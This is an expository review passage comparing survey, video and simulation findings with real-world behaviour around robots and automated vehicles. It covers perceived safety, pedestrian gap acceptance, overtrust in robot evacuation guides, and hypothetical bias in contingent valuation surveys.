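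The differences between the groups were mostly small and did not all go in the same direction. When the task was to follow the robot, people who watched a video of the real robot rated its competence at 5.05 out of 7, while those who followed it themselves rated it at 4.65. When the task was to inspect pictures, people who took part rated the robot as more competent than those who watched did. People thought the simulated robot was better than the real one at understanding others. Tsoi and colleagues concluded that results from videos and simulations may not always carry over to real encounters, and that an interactive simulation is preferable to a video.

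Discomfort is the measure most relevant to perceived safety. Neither simulating the robot nor having people watch instead of take part had a significant overall effect on it. But average discomfort with the real robot was only a little above 2 on a seven-point scale, so there was little discomfort that a video could have failed to produce. The experiment would have been more informative with a robot that made people more uncomfortable.

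*VID2REAL HRI*, by Hauser, Chan and colleagues, is more positive about video. They filmed a four-legged robot from the viewpoint of a person walking towards a university building. The robot needed someone to press the button that opened the door. In the simplest version, it stopped at the door and waited. In the others, it turned its head towards the person, asked for help aloud, or did both. They showed all four versions to 385 people online, who rated the robot's social intelligence and how closely the response of the person in the video matched what they would have done themselves.

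The researchers then tried two of the versions on 26 people at the same door, with a hidden operator controlling the robot. When it turned its head and asked for help, 11 of 13 people opened the door, compared with one of 13 when it only waited. Online, people's willingness to help had averaged 4.38 out of 5 when the robot asked and 3.37 when it waited. The videos also came close to predicting how much the robot's behaviour would improve its rating for social intelligence, which rose by 0.68 points online and 0.52 at the door.

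The videos were much worse at predicting how many people would help when the robot didn't ask. A score of 3.37 can't be converted into a percentage, but it is above the middle of the scale, while only one person in 13 actually helped. Someone walking past a stationary robot may not realise that it needs to get inside, but asking people questions about a video of the encounter in effect tells them that something is expected of them.

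The two verdicts are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of prediction. Tsoi and colleagues kept the robot's behaviour the same in every group and compared the ratings, which tests level prediction. They therefore could not find out whether a video would identify the better way of moving. Hauser and colleagues changed the robot's behaviour and asked whether the change had the same effect at the door, which tests effect prediction. Their evidence for level prediction is no better than that of Tsoi and colleagues, and it is worse for helping without a request.

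Both comparisons also have sampling problems. Tsoi and colleagues recruited the people who met the real robot through flyers and word of mouth, and everyone else through an online platform, so some of the differences in results may come from differences between the participants. In the study by Hauser and colleagues, the average age was 39 online and 21 at the door. This age gap makes the agreement about the effect of asking more impressive, but it is also another possible explanation for the disagreement about levels.

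### Do people feel less safe away from the real machine?

In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) studied ten workers at a forklift factory in Hamburg. AGVs are automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around factories and warehouses. Each worker stood still while a large AGV drove towards them, slowed to 0.8 metres a second and swerved around them. It followed an aggressive path that passed close to the worker, a calm path that left plenty of room, or a medium path between the two. The workers experienced all three paths with the real vehicle and in virtual reality, which this time included realistic driving sounds.

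The workers rated each encounter on a five-point scale from "much too unsafe" to "much safer than necessary". Their ratings averaged 0.7 points lower in virtual reality than with the real vehicle. In both settings, they rated the calm path safest and the aggressive path least safe. They also tended to say the virtual vehicle seemed closer and faster than the real one. Three of them felt less safe in virtual reality even though they knew nothing could happen to them.

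A difference of 0.7 points can change a design even when the order of the options stays the same. In virtual reality, the median rating for the calm path was 3, the middle of the scale, which suggests that the workers found it about right. With the real vehicle, the median was 4, towards the "safer than necessary" end of the scale. A designer who used only virtual reality might therefore give workers more room than they want, which takes up extra space and time in a warehouse.

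During each encounter, the workers also squeezed a trigger to show how threatened they felt. The order of the paths was less reliable on this measure. The workers squeezed longest on the aggressive path in both settings, but in virtual reality they squeezed for an average of 2.4 seconds on the calm path and 1.8 seconds on the medium one. With only ten workers and wide variation between them, Howey and colleagues could not establish whether the calm and medium paths differed.

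A cycling study found a similar shift in ratings. Researchers in Davis, California, had 20 women students ride along three kinds of road and rate their comfort and safety on a ten-point scale. Another 1,203 women students watched ten-second clips from the riders' helmet cameras and imagined being on the bicycle. The viewers' ratings were 1 to 1.5 points lower, but the pattern of high and low scores on each road was similar.

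The choice of clips may explain some of this bias. The researchers showed viewers equal numbers of clips with no traffic, light traffic, moderate traffic, and either heavy traffic or a possible conflict, but the riders had only occasionally met heavier traffic. The bias remained when the researchers compared the riders with viewers who had similar attitudes to cycling, but the most confident viewers rated two of the three roads higher than the riders did. A survey of confident cyclists could therefore make a road look safer than it feels to the average rider, even though imagining the ride tends to lower the ratings.

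These two studies suggest that people feel less safe when they only imagine or simulate an encounter. *No Need for Speed?* (Song, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with a fast delivery robot. The researchers filmed the robot driving down a university corridor towards a walking person at seven speeds, from 1 to 7 miles an hour. In the video study, 74 people pressed a button when they thought they should get out of its way. In the corridor, 26 people stood beside an open door as the robot drove at them, and stepped through it when the robot came too close. Both groups rated how safe they felt on a seven-point scale.

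| Robot's speed | Distance on video | Distance in the corridor | Safety rating on video | Safety rating in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mph | 5.1 m | 1.5 m | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 4 mph | 7.4 m | 3.2 m | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 7 mph | 9.1 m | 4.6 m | 3.4 | 2.6 |

At walking pace and above, people felt less safe with the real robot than with the video, but they let the real robot come much closer before they moved. From the safety ratings alone, we would have expected them to move while it was farther away.

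Part of the difference in distance comes from Song and colleagues' setup. The person filming walked towards the robot at 0.84 metres a second, while people in the corridor stood still, so the gap closed faster on video. Dividing each distance by the closing speed gives a fairer comparison. At 1 mile an hour, people reacted when the robot was about 3.9 seconds away on video and 3.3 seconds away in the corridor. At 7 miles an hour, the times were 2.3 and 1.5 seconds. People still waited longer in the corridor, but the two settings differ much less in time than in distance. The instructions probably contributed to the remaining difference, because video participants chose the right time to change their path, while those in the corridor, who had a doorway next to them, waited until they felt uncomfortable or unsafe.

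The conflicting safety ratings may reflect how threatening the real machine was. The vehicle in Hamburg slowed down and steered around the worker, and the cyclists mostly had uneventful rides. A real encounter there may have reassured people, while a headset or a selection of clips may have made the situation seem worse than it was. A video can't fully convey how frightening it is to have a robot drive straight at you at 7 miles an hour. The delivery robot's ratings fit this explanation, since they were equal at the lowest speed and differed at higher speeds. But the explanation was proposed after the results were known, and nobody has tested it by using a gentle and a threatening version of the same machine in both settings.

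People's decisions don't consistently become bolder on a screen or in a headset either. Participants were more willing to cross in front of Fuest and colleagues' early-braking car when they saw it on a screen, but people who watched Song and colleagues' robot on video chose to move out of its way sooner. In Schneider and colleagues' test-track experiment, people wearing headsets accepted fewer gaps between cars than people beside the track. A designer therefore can't correct survey answers by assuming that people overstate their fear in ratings and then overstate how boldly they would act.

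### When the order of the options holds

The direction of an effect has transferred more reliably than the level of people's answers, at least where the options were far apart and the medium showed the difference. For every extra mile an hour of robot speed, Song and colleagues estimated that people wanted another 0.65 metres of distance on video and another 0.53 metres in the corridor. A designer could have learned from the videos that a faster robot must signal earlier, and roughly how much earlier, although the distances from the videos were far too large. For passing distance, workers in Hamburg rated the three paths in the same order in both settings.

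The order was less reliable for options that were closer together, such as the medium and calm paths when workers used the trigger. It also failed when the format hid the relevant cue, as the overhead view did with the robot's nod. The two ambiguous cars may have swapped ranks for a related reason. They were distinguished by a change of speed in the last few metres, and people in different settings waited for different lengths of time before deciding.

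Researchers tend to choose large differences when they check an online result in person, because small ones require too many participants. Hauser and colleagues tested only the simplest and the most elaborate of their four robot behaviours at a real door. Based on their online ratings, 22 people would be enough to compare those two, but they would have needed 6,902 to find out whether the robot seemed more socially intelligent when it turned its head or when it asked aloud. The successful checks are therefore mostly on questions where a designer might have guessed the answer, and there is much less evidence on close choices, where a survey would be most useful.

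## From feeling safe to moving: distance, crossing and following

Few of the comparisons between screens and real machines could test whether a person's ratings predict how that person moves, because this requires ratings and movements from the same people. If the ratings do predict movement, a warehouse manager could survey the staff and have the robots leave more room for workers who say they are nervous.

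### Fear, attitude and distance

Haney, Ammons and Choi (2026), in *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, recorded people's feelings and movement around a virtual robot. In a room with projected walls, 56 people walked to a shelf, picked up a box and loaded it onto a warehouse robot. Each person did this 18 times, with robots of different heights and speeds and on straight or curved routes. After each trial, they rated their fear from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much").

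Average fear rose from 1.05 with the slowest robot to 1.17 with the fastest. The change was statistically significant but tiny, and people's average walking speed did not change significantly with the robot's speed. This is weak evidence that fear has no effect on movement, because participants hardly feared the virtual robot. The room was also only about four metres wide, so they had little space to walk differently.

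Haney and colleagues came closer to testing whether a survey can predict how an individual behaves. Participants first filled in a 14-question scale of negative attitudes towards robots. Those with more negative attitudes took longer to reach the box, but their attitudes did not predict their walking speed, how far they stayed from the robot or how much fear they reported. A manager therefore could not have used the scale to work out who needed more space.

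Researchers often treat the distance people keep from a robot as a sign of how safe they feel. According to a 2024 review cited by Haney and colleagues, people have generally kept farther away, hesitated more and moved more slowly when they felt less safe. The results for individual robot features are less consistent. In one experiment that Haney and colleagues summarise, people let a robot come closer when it approached slowly, but in two others its speed made no difference.

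Distance can also change for reasons unrelated to fear. In Haney and colleagues' experiment, people got furthest from the slowest robot, which they feared least, probably because they could walk away from it more easily. In a narrow space, people may have no choice about distance. Amazon warehouse workers told Fraune and Knepper, in *But Where Are You Going?!*, that they wanted robots to stay 10 to 15 feet (3 to 4.6 metres) away. At a site where one of the researchers worked a shift, most walkways were only 1.2 to 1.8 metres wide, so a worker who passes a robot there at arm's length may still want it three metres away.

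Safety ratings seem to be related to people's physical responses. In the quiz-game experiment by Akalin and colleagues, a computer model estimated participants' safety ratings better from physiological signals than from facial expressions, although an earlier experiment they cite found no relationship between heart rate and people's sense of security. Neither finding shows what people would do, and Akalin and colleagues did not measure how participants walked or how far they stayed from the robot.

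### Stress beside a road in Delft

For her master's thesis *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles* (2017), Ana Rodríguez Palmeiro tested how 24 students reacted to a real car. They stood beside a closed road in Delft, the Netherlands, while a Toyota Prius approached 20 times. In most approaches, the person in the passenger seat secretly drove with a joystick. The person behind the wheel either watched the road or read a newspaper, and the car sometimes had "self-driving" signs on its roof or on its bonnet and doors.

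Participants took a step forward at the first moment they would have crossed and a step back at the last moment they thought it was safe, but they did not cross. Rodríguez Palmeiro measured how far away the car was when they stepped back, a distance known as the critical gap. A larger gap means a more cautious pedestrian. After each approach, participants rated their stress from 0 to 10.

Twenty participants noticed the signs, and 14 of them said the signs had influenced their decision. Twenty noticed the newspaper, and 19 of them said it had. Yet the critical gaps did not differ significantly between the versions of the car. When the joystick was in use, people stepped back an average of 6.2 seconds before the car reached them if the driver was watching the road, and 6.1 to 6.4 seconds before if the driver was not.

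People may have been wrong about what influenced them, or the influences may have been real but cancelled out. Seven participants said the signs made them feel less safe or made them more doubtful or careful, while three said they assumed the car would stop for them. If the first group stepped back earlier and the second group later, the average could stay the same. Testing this would require comparing each group's critical gaps with and without the signs. Some participants also had little reason to change their behaviour, since nine of the 20 who answered a question about it thought a person had been driving normally throughout.

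Rodríguez Palmeiro also correlated participants' reported stress with their critical gaps. With the newspaper, people who reported more stress tended to have smaller critical gaps, and the correlation of −0.52 was statistically significant. For the other four versions of the car, the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.10, and none was significant. Participants' trust in self-driving cars was hardly related to their critical gaps, with correlations between −0.21 and 0.12.

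In the stronger correlation, the more stressed participants tended to let the car come closer before stepping back. This is surprising, because if stress made people cautious, they would have stepped back while the car was still far away. One possible reason is that participants rated their stress afterwards, and standing ready to cross as a car gets close is stressful. In that case, the behaviour would have caused the feeling, and the rating could not be used to predict the behaviour.

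### How equal ratings can go with different crossings

A standard way to describe a pedestrian's decisions is a gap-acceptance curve, which gives the probability that a person will cross in a gap of a particular length:

P(cross) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g − c) / s))

Here g is the gap in seconds before the vehicle arrives. The person's critical gap, c, is the gap at which they would cross half the time. It is also in seconds, and differs slightly from the distance measured in Delft. When s is small, the person refuses almost every gap a little below c and accepts almost every gap a little above it, and their decisions become less consistent as s grows. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

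Suppose three people all rate their safety near driverless cars as 5 out of 7. Maya has a critical gap of 4 seconds and Tom has one of 6 seconds, and both are consistent (s = 0.5). Ruth's critical gap is 5 seconds, but her decisions vary a lot (s = 2). The formula gives these probabilities of crossing:

| Gap | Maya | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 12% | Under 1% | 27% |
| 4 seconds | 50% | 2% | 38% |
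| 5 seconds | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 6 seconds | 98% | 50% | 62% |
| 7 seconds | Over 99% | 88% | 73% |

With a 5-second gap, Maya will probably cross and Tom will probably wait, although they gave the same rating. With a 10-second gap, all three would usually cross, so a researcher who tested only long gaps would miss their differences. Ruth is the most likely of the three to step into a dangerous 3-second gap, even though her critical gap is longer than Maya's. A single safety rating can't show both where a person's limit is and how consistently they keep to it.

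The ratings might be equal because people behave differently. Maya feels safe crossing in gaps of 5 seconds, and Tom feels safe because he waits for gaps of 7. Each chose a gap they were comfortable with, so asking afterwards how safe they felt would not reveal that Tom is more cautious. It would be better to show both of them the same 5-second gap and ask whether they would cross.

### How poor measurement hides a relationship

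Researchers can find a weak correlation between ratings and behaviour even if the two are closely related, because both measures are imperfect. A rating depends partly on how a person interpreted the question that day, and a single crossing depends partly on chance. A measure's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Researchers often estimate it by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results.

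The attenuation formula shows how much imperfect reliability weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the behaviour)

Suppose the true correlation between feeling safe and crossing boldly is 0.5, the rating has a reliability of 0.7 and the measure of crossing has a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation would average about 0.26, which is 0.5 times the square root of 0.7 × 0.4. A researcher would need about 110 participants to have a good chance of detecting it, compared with about 30 for a correlation of 0.5. With 24 participants, an observed correlation of 0.26 would be compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a strong positive one.

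The results from Delft suggest that behaviour was harder to measure than feelings. People who reported more stress than others with one version of the car usually did so with the other versions too, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.91. For critical gaps, the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.67. If the averages of these figures (0.80 and 0.50) are rough estimates of reliability, the true correlations between stress and critical gap would be about 1.6 times as large as the observed ones. The average observed correlation for the five versions would go from −0.18 to −0.29, but the one for the newspaper version would become −0.82, which is implausibly strong. The correction enlarges chance errors as well as real relationships, so it can't make up for the experiment being small.

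Recording more crossings per person helps more. If one crossing has a reliability of 0.4, the average of four similar ones has a reliability of about 0.73. In the example above, the expected correlation would rise from 0.26 to 0.36 without any change to the questionnaire.

Better measurement can show that feelings and behaviour are related, but it doesn't necessarily make the ratings more useful to a cart. Averaging four crossings removes some of the chance variation from the data, whereas a cart has to predict what someone will do in a single encounter, where that variation is still present.

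### One feeling, opposite acts

Frightened people don't all move in the same way, so a researcher who counts speeding up as boldness and stopping as caution may record opposite behaviour from two equally frightened people. If half of them speed up and half slow down, fear will have no correlation with walking speed even though it changed how all of them walked.

People can also recognise a danger and still do what a machine asks. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) describes an experiment in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. A survey about whether the robot might be dangerous would have correctly recorded that these people saw a threat, but their answers would have been a poor guide to whether they let the robot in.

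Hurry can change behaviour without changing how safe people feel. If Tom is late for a train, his critical gap might fall from 6 seconds to 4. He would then cross in the same gaps as Maya, though his opinion of driverless cars had not changed. People answering a survey at a desk are not in that hurry, unless the question asks them to imagine it.

People walking alone in Greenwich moved aside for the pods more often than people in groups did. Groups may find it harder to rearrange themselves on a path, or they may expect the pod to go around them. Either way, ratings from individuals would not predict this difference unless the researchers also asked who the respondents usually walked with.

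The evidence on distraction is mixed. On the Austrian campus, people answering trivia questions on their phones rarely stopped for a robot. But researchers who filmed 498 people walking past two cleaning robots in an underground passage in Ulm, Germany, found that looking at a phone had no significant effect. Of the 38 people who did so, 50% kept to their original path, compared with 45% of the others. The size of the robot mattered more, as 52% kept to their path near the smaller robot and 36% near the larger one.

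Poor measurement may have hidden an effect of phones in Ulm. When a second person independently coded some of the videos, the two coders often disagreed about who was distracted and whether people had changed direction. The attenuation formula applies to observations as well as questionnaires, which is easy to forget when judging a survey against behaviour.

Habits can override both people's feelings and their training. Amazon trains its warehouse workers to use their voices and hand signals at intersections, but Fraune and Knepper report that workers rarely do. Instead, they work out where others are heading from cues such as whether a pallet jack is empty or full. Workers asked how they would approach a robot at an intersection might describe their training but then follow their usual habits.

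### Following a robot that had got lost

The largest gap between predicted and actual behaviour comes from emergency evacuation experiments. Robinette, Wagner and Howard first tested robot guides in computer simulations. People recruited online tried to escape a maze and chose at the start of each round whether to have a robot guide. In some versions, the robot guided them badly in the first round. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) found a significant loss of trust after a single failure.

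Whether people acted on that loss of trust depended on what was at stake. In one version, the researchers offered a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. After a bad first round, people reported less trust, but many still chose the robot in the second, explaining that a poor guide was better than none. In another version, participants had to imagine an emergency in which their character would survive only if it got out within 30 seconds. After one failure, the number who chose to follow the robot fell by 50%, roughly matching the fall in reported trust. In the bonus version, the number fell by 30%.

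In a later, more realistic simulation, a robot led people through an office building to a meeting room, either directly or by a needlessly long route, and then an emergency occurred. People who had taken the long route trusted the robot less and were less willing to let it guide them out. The researchers therefore expected people in a real building to refuse to follow a robot that had got lost.

In one experiment, a robot secretly controlled by an experimenter led each participant to a meeting room, in some cases after going round in circles in another room. The experimenters then filled a corridor with harmless artificial smoke and set off the fire alarms. When participants came out into the smoke, the robot pointed them away from the route they had come in by, contradicting an emergency exit sign. According to the first report of the experiment, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation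 scenarios* (2016), all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly.

Wagner's later account covers 42 people. All 13 who had seen the robot work properly followed it, and 27 of the 29 who had seen it fail either followed it or stayed beside it. Most said they had noticed the earlier mistake. "We absolutely didn't expect this," one of the researchers said in a press release from the Georgia Tech Research Institute. The release suggests that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency.

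Participants' answers about trust are hard to interpret, because 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner thinks they worked out their answer from what they had already done. These answers would closely match behaviour, but that would not mean that a survey before the alarm could have predicted who would follow. The stress ratings in Delft may have the same problem. To test prediction, researchers need to ask people before they act.

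Danger partly explains the contrast with the simulations, but some participants assumed the smoke was part of the experiment, and others said they did not feel in immediate danger. People followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic.

A difference in how people decided may matter more. In the simulations, participants had to say whether they wanted the robot's help, which gave them a reason to think about its record. In the smoky corridor, the robot only pointed. Many participants did not notice the exit sign, and Wagner suggests they may not have realised they had a choice. If so, a survey question about whether to trust the robot would be about a decision that people in the corridor never made.

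*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* supports the idea that the simulations failed for reasons other than being virtual. The researchers repeated an earlier real-world evacuation experiment in virtual reality, matching the buildings and the task. A fire alarm sounded while participants were reading, and a robot tried to lead them to a distant exit instead of nearer, familiar ones. Participants' exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were similar in the two settings. A simulation may predict what people do in an evacuation if it also reproduces how they come to face the choice.

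### What changes with practice

People's ratings of machines can improve within an hour. In *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (Zou, Ogle and colleagues, 2024), 50 people each made 27 crossings on virtual roads where all the cars were driverless. The cars used coloured lights to show whether they would yield, and participants learned beforehand what the lights meant. Afterwards, participants viewed driverless cars more favourably and had more trust that the cars would work properly. Those who described themselves as more aggressive pedestrians were less likely to change their minds. Meeting real robotaxis on a public road also increased people's trust.

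There is less evidence that people change how they move. Over Haney and colleagues' 18 trials, participants became less surprised by the robot and trusted it more, but their walking speed and distance from it did not change. In Delft, the average critical gap was about the same in the last approaches as in the first. Both experiments limited what people could do, since one took place in a small room and the other did not let anyone cross. Even so, designers have reason not to treat rising trust as a sign that people are taking more risks.

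These experiments each lasted about an hour and a half at most, so they can't show whether people become bolder after months of living with the machines, as Millard-Ball's argument about self-driving cars suggests they could. To find out, researchers would need to survey the same pedestrians repeatedly, film them at the same crossings and record how the vehicles behaved. Without the vehicle records, they couldn't tell whether people who stepped out earlier after six months had become more confident or were responding to a software change that made the cars brake sooner.

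Warehouses would be a convenient place for such a study, since the same workers may see robots all day for years. But Fraune and Knepper point out that workers, unlike volunteers in a laboratory, can't easily leave if they dislike a robot. If a worker walks calmly past one after a year, a researcher couldn't tell from the worker's movements alone whether they have come to feel safe or still dislike the robot but have a job to do.

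## Hypothetical bias in surveys that ask what people would pay

Economists were checking survey answers against behaviour long before anyone surveyed people about delivery robots. The comparison is also simpler with money, because what people say they would pay and what they actually pay are both in dollars, whereas a safety rating and a step to the side have no common unit. An influential early comparison appeared in 1972, and economists have since made enough of them to estimate how large hypothetical bias usually is and to test ways of reducing it.

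### How contingent valuation works

Much of this research concerns contingent valuation, which uses surveys to estimate what people would pay for something that has no market price. One of the best-known examples followed the wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in 1989. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, describes a survey he and colleagues carried out for the state. They estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Other economists put the loss from cancelled recreation trips at only $4 million, so nearly all of the value came from people who cared about the coast but had no plans to go there, and records of their behaviour could not have revealed it.

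A careful survey of this kind has five steps:

1. The researchers describe a problem and a government plan to deal with it, often using maps and photographs.
2. They explain that everyone would have to pay for the plan, usually through a tax or a utility bill.
3. They give each respondent one price, chosen at random, and ask for a vote for or against the plan at that price.
4. They ask why the respondent voted that way and whether they believed the description.
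5. They calculate an average value from the share of yes votes at each price.

Suppose a town surveys residents about cleaning up a lake, then holds a real vote among similar residents, who will have to pay. The figures below are invented.

| Price | Yes in the survey | Yes in the real vote |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 80% | 60% |
| $20 | 60% | 40% |
| $40 | 30% | 20% |
| $80 | 10% | 5% |

A cautious way to estimate the average is to assume each person would pay no more than the highest listed price they would accept. In the survey, 20% would pay $10 but not $20, 30% would pay $20 but not $40, 20% would pay $40 but not $80, and 10% would pay $80. The average is therefore 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 80, or $24. The same calculation for the real vote gives $16.

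Economists usually measure hypothetical bias as the ratio of the stated amount to the actual amount, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. Here the ratio is 24 / 16 = 1.5, so the survey overstated what people would pay by 50%.

### How large the bias is

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 ratios of stated to actual amounts from 28 studies. They included only studies that used the same method to find both amounts, because a difference in method could otherwise look like hypothetical bias. The median ratio was 1.35 and the mean was 2.60.

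Ten of the 83 comparisons account for most of that gap. Their ratios averaged 10.3, while the other 73 averaged 1.54. Because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, a few surveys in which people paid almost nothing can raise the mean far more than any survey can lower it. In half of the comparisons, people overstated their valuations by 35% or less. The factor of two or three that economists often cited describes the mean. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern that would explain the extreme cases, so a researcher planning a new survey can't be sure of avoiding one.

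Newer reviews have found similar figures. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, compiled 462 ratios from 87 studies, with a median of 1.41 and a mean of 2.11. They drew partly on the studies in earlier reviews, so their results are not fully independent confirmation.

*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found a smaller bias in 77 studies of private goods and services. People overstated what they would pay by 21% on average, and understated it in 16 of the 115 comparisons. Part of the difference arises because Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios of stated to actual payments, so ratios of 2 and 0.5 average to 1 instead of 1.25. They also excluded two extreme cases, including one in which people said they would pay $109 and paid $12.

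The reviews disagree about what makes the bias larger. Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students and less when the same people gave both the stated and the actual amounts. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite on both points. They also found that asking people directly for a price was more accurate than inferring it from choices among several products, contrary to what most marketing researchers believed. But *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), a review of 131 studies, found that experiments in which people choose among options reduced the bias. The economics research therefore offers no clear guidance on whether survey respondents should rate each thing a cart might do or choose between them.

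There is more consistent evidence that the bias grows with the amount people state. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, the predicted ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.84 when people said they would pay about $7 and 2.59 when they said about $27. Some of this pattern would appear whatever the cause of the bias, because people who exaggerate more also state higher amounts.

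### When truth is the best answer

Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, argue that economists should not treat all survey questions as hypothetical. In a consequential survey, respondents believe their answers may affect a decision they care about. In an inconsequential one, every answer serves them equally well, so economic theory can't predict what they will say. Self-interested people answering a consequential question will say whatever makes their preferred outcome more likely, whether or not it is true.

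Suppose a city surveys residents about cleaning up a lake, which would cost every household a compulsory $30 tax. Anna thinks that answering yes instead of no would raise the chance of a clean-up by *p*. If a clean lake is worth *v* dollars to her, her expected gain from saying yes is

gain = p × (v − 30)

If *p* is one in a thousand, saying yes gains Anna 2 cents on average if a clean lake is worth $50 to her, and loses her 1 cent if it is worth only $20. She does best to tell the truth in both cases, and for any *p* above zero, as long as the city can make her pay and her answer doesn't affect any later offer.

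Now suppose a charity asks Anna whether she would donate $30 to clean up the lake, and will start a campaign if enough people say yes. A clean lake is worth $20 to her, so she would not donate $30. But saying yes makes a campaign more likely, and she can leave the donating to others. If her yes raises the chance of a clean lake by one in a thousand, it is worth 2 cents to her and commits her to nothing, so her best answer is yes even though it is false.

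Surveys about new products create a similar incentive, because people can say they would buy a product and wait until it is on sale to decide. For a product already on sale, customers may get a lower price by seeming reluctant. Carson and Groves report that surveys tend to overpredict sales of new products and to make customers for existing ones look more sensitive to price than they are in shops. Offering several options can also discourage truthful answers. If Anna's favourite of three plans has no chance of being chosen, she may do better to name her second choice, as some voters do in elections.

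The theory also has some support from real votes. In Rhode Island, researchers surveyed people about a water supply plan before a binding referendum on it. At $250, the price that later appeared on the ballot, 48% of survey respondents favoured the plan, and 46% of voters approved it.

However, the theory does not explain why people overstate so consistently when their answers have no consequences, since they then have no reason to prefer a high answer. An earlier review that Murphy and colleagues cite found overstatement in 34 of 39 comparisons. Carson and Groves suggest that participants in laboratory experiments may hope a high answer will get them into a later round with real money. Respondents may also want to seem generous, or may not bother to work out a strategy that gains them 2 cents.

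Carson and Groves have a stronger objection to using donations as the benchmark. Suppose a clean lake is worth $50 to Anna, she says she would donate $40, and she gives $10 because she expects others to pay. The usual calculation divides what she said by what she gave, for a ratio of 4. Her answer was a bad forecast of her donation, but it was closer than the donation to what the lake was worth to her, so whether the survey failed depends on whether the researcher wanted to know her donation or the lake's value to her.

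### Remedies and how well they work

The most direct remedy is to warn respondents about the bias, typically by telling them that more people say yes in surveys than vote yes when they have to pay. Economists call this cheap talk. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, reviewed 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowered stated values by about 20% on average. That would reduce the $24 from the lake survey to about $19, still above the $16 people actually paid.

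Cheap talk can lower answers without making them more accurate. If a survey had no bias, lowering its answers by 20% would create one. Carson and Groves point out that respondents might also take the cheap-talk warning as a hint that the plan is worse than it sounds, or that other people will avoid paying. But Penn and Hu found that cheap talk worked better where the actual bias was larger, which would be unlikely if it lowered every answer by the same proportion.

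A second remedy is to ask people who say yes how certain they are, and to count the uncertain ones as no. In the lake survey, 60% said yes at $20 but only 40% voted yes. If a third of those who said yes were unsure, counting them as no would remove the error. *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys* (Loomis, 2014) reports that researchers can use certainty ratings to bring stated amounts into line with actual donations. But researchers have to decide how certain a person must be to count as a yes. If they have data on real payments, they can choose the cut-off that matches them, but surveys are most useful when there are no such data.

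Researchers can also use a consequentiality script, which tells respondents that the results will inform a real decision. Penn and Hu's 2018 review found that consequentiality, cheap talk and certainty questions all significantly reduced the bias. Carson and Groves cite one comparison in which stressing the consequences produced values similar to those from cheap talk, and both sets of values were lower than when the survey seemed very hypothetical. An advantage of a consequentiality script is that it doesn't tell people which way to change their answers. It works only if they believe it, and it would be dishonest if nobody intended to use the results.

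In the studies that Atozou and colleagues reviewed, the median ratio was 1.58 without any such remedy and 1.08 with one. Murphy and colleagues compared results with and without a remedy within nine studies, and the median fell from 2.66 to 1.18. But 2.66 is about twice the median for all their comparisons, so researchers seem to have tested remedies mostly where the bias was unusually large. A remedy would probably reduce the bias less in an ordinary survey.

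### Whether the answers should guide policy

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the US government had to decide whether surveys could help set the damages that polluters pay. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put the question to a panel of experts led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel concluded that the surveys could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process", in which a court would weigh them with other evidence (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993, *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*).

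The panel set demanding conditions for such surveys. Researchers should preferably interview people in person, ask for a yes or no vote, and remind respondents of other things they could spend the money on. When in doubt, they should choose the design that gives the lower value. Even under these conditions, the panel expected people to overstate what they would pay, but it thought no automatic correction was possible.

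The panel was also troubled by a study in which people said they would pay as much to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds as to save 200,000. Those respondents may have been expressing general support for wildlife or paying for the good feeling of helping. The panel therefore wanted researchers to show that answers depend on the size of the benefit.

In *Contingent Valuation* (2012), published alongside Carson's defence of the method, Hausman called it "hopeless". He argued that respondents often have no stable preferences about such goods and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". He proposed a stricter test with three groups. One group values saving a stretch of coast, another values saving a second stretch after learning that the first is safe, and the third values saving both. The first two values should add up to the third, but he expected their sum to be much larger. Until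 surveys routinely pass this test, Hausman would give them "zero weight in public decision-making" and leave decisions to the political process and to experts' estimates of what restoration would cost.

Carson replied that respondents in the bird study had also read that the deaths amounted to "much less than 1%" of the population in one version and "about 2%" in another, so they had good reason to regard the losses as similar. When another economist repeated the study with 1% and 10%, people would pay significantly more to prevent the larger loss. Carson had also found 30 tests in which the amount people would pay depended on the size of the benefit. He argued that failing the adding-up test doesn't show that people lack preferences, since students failed a similar test with coffee and pizza.

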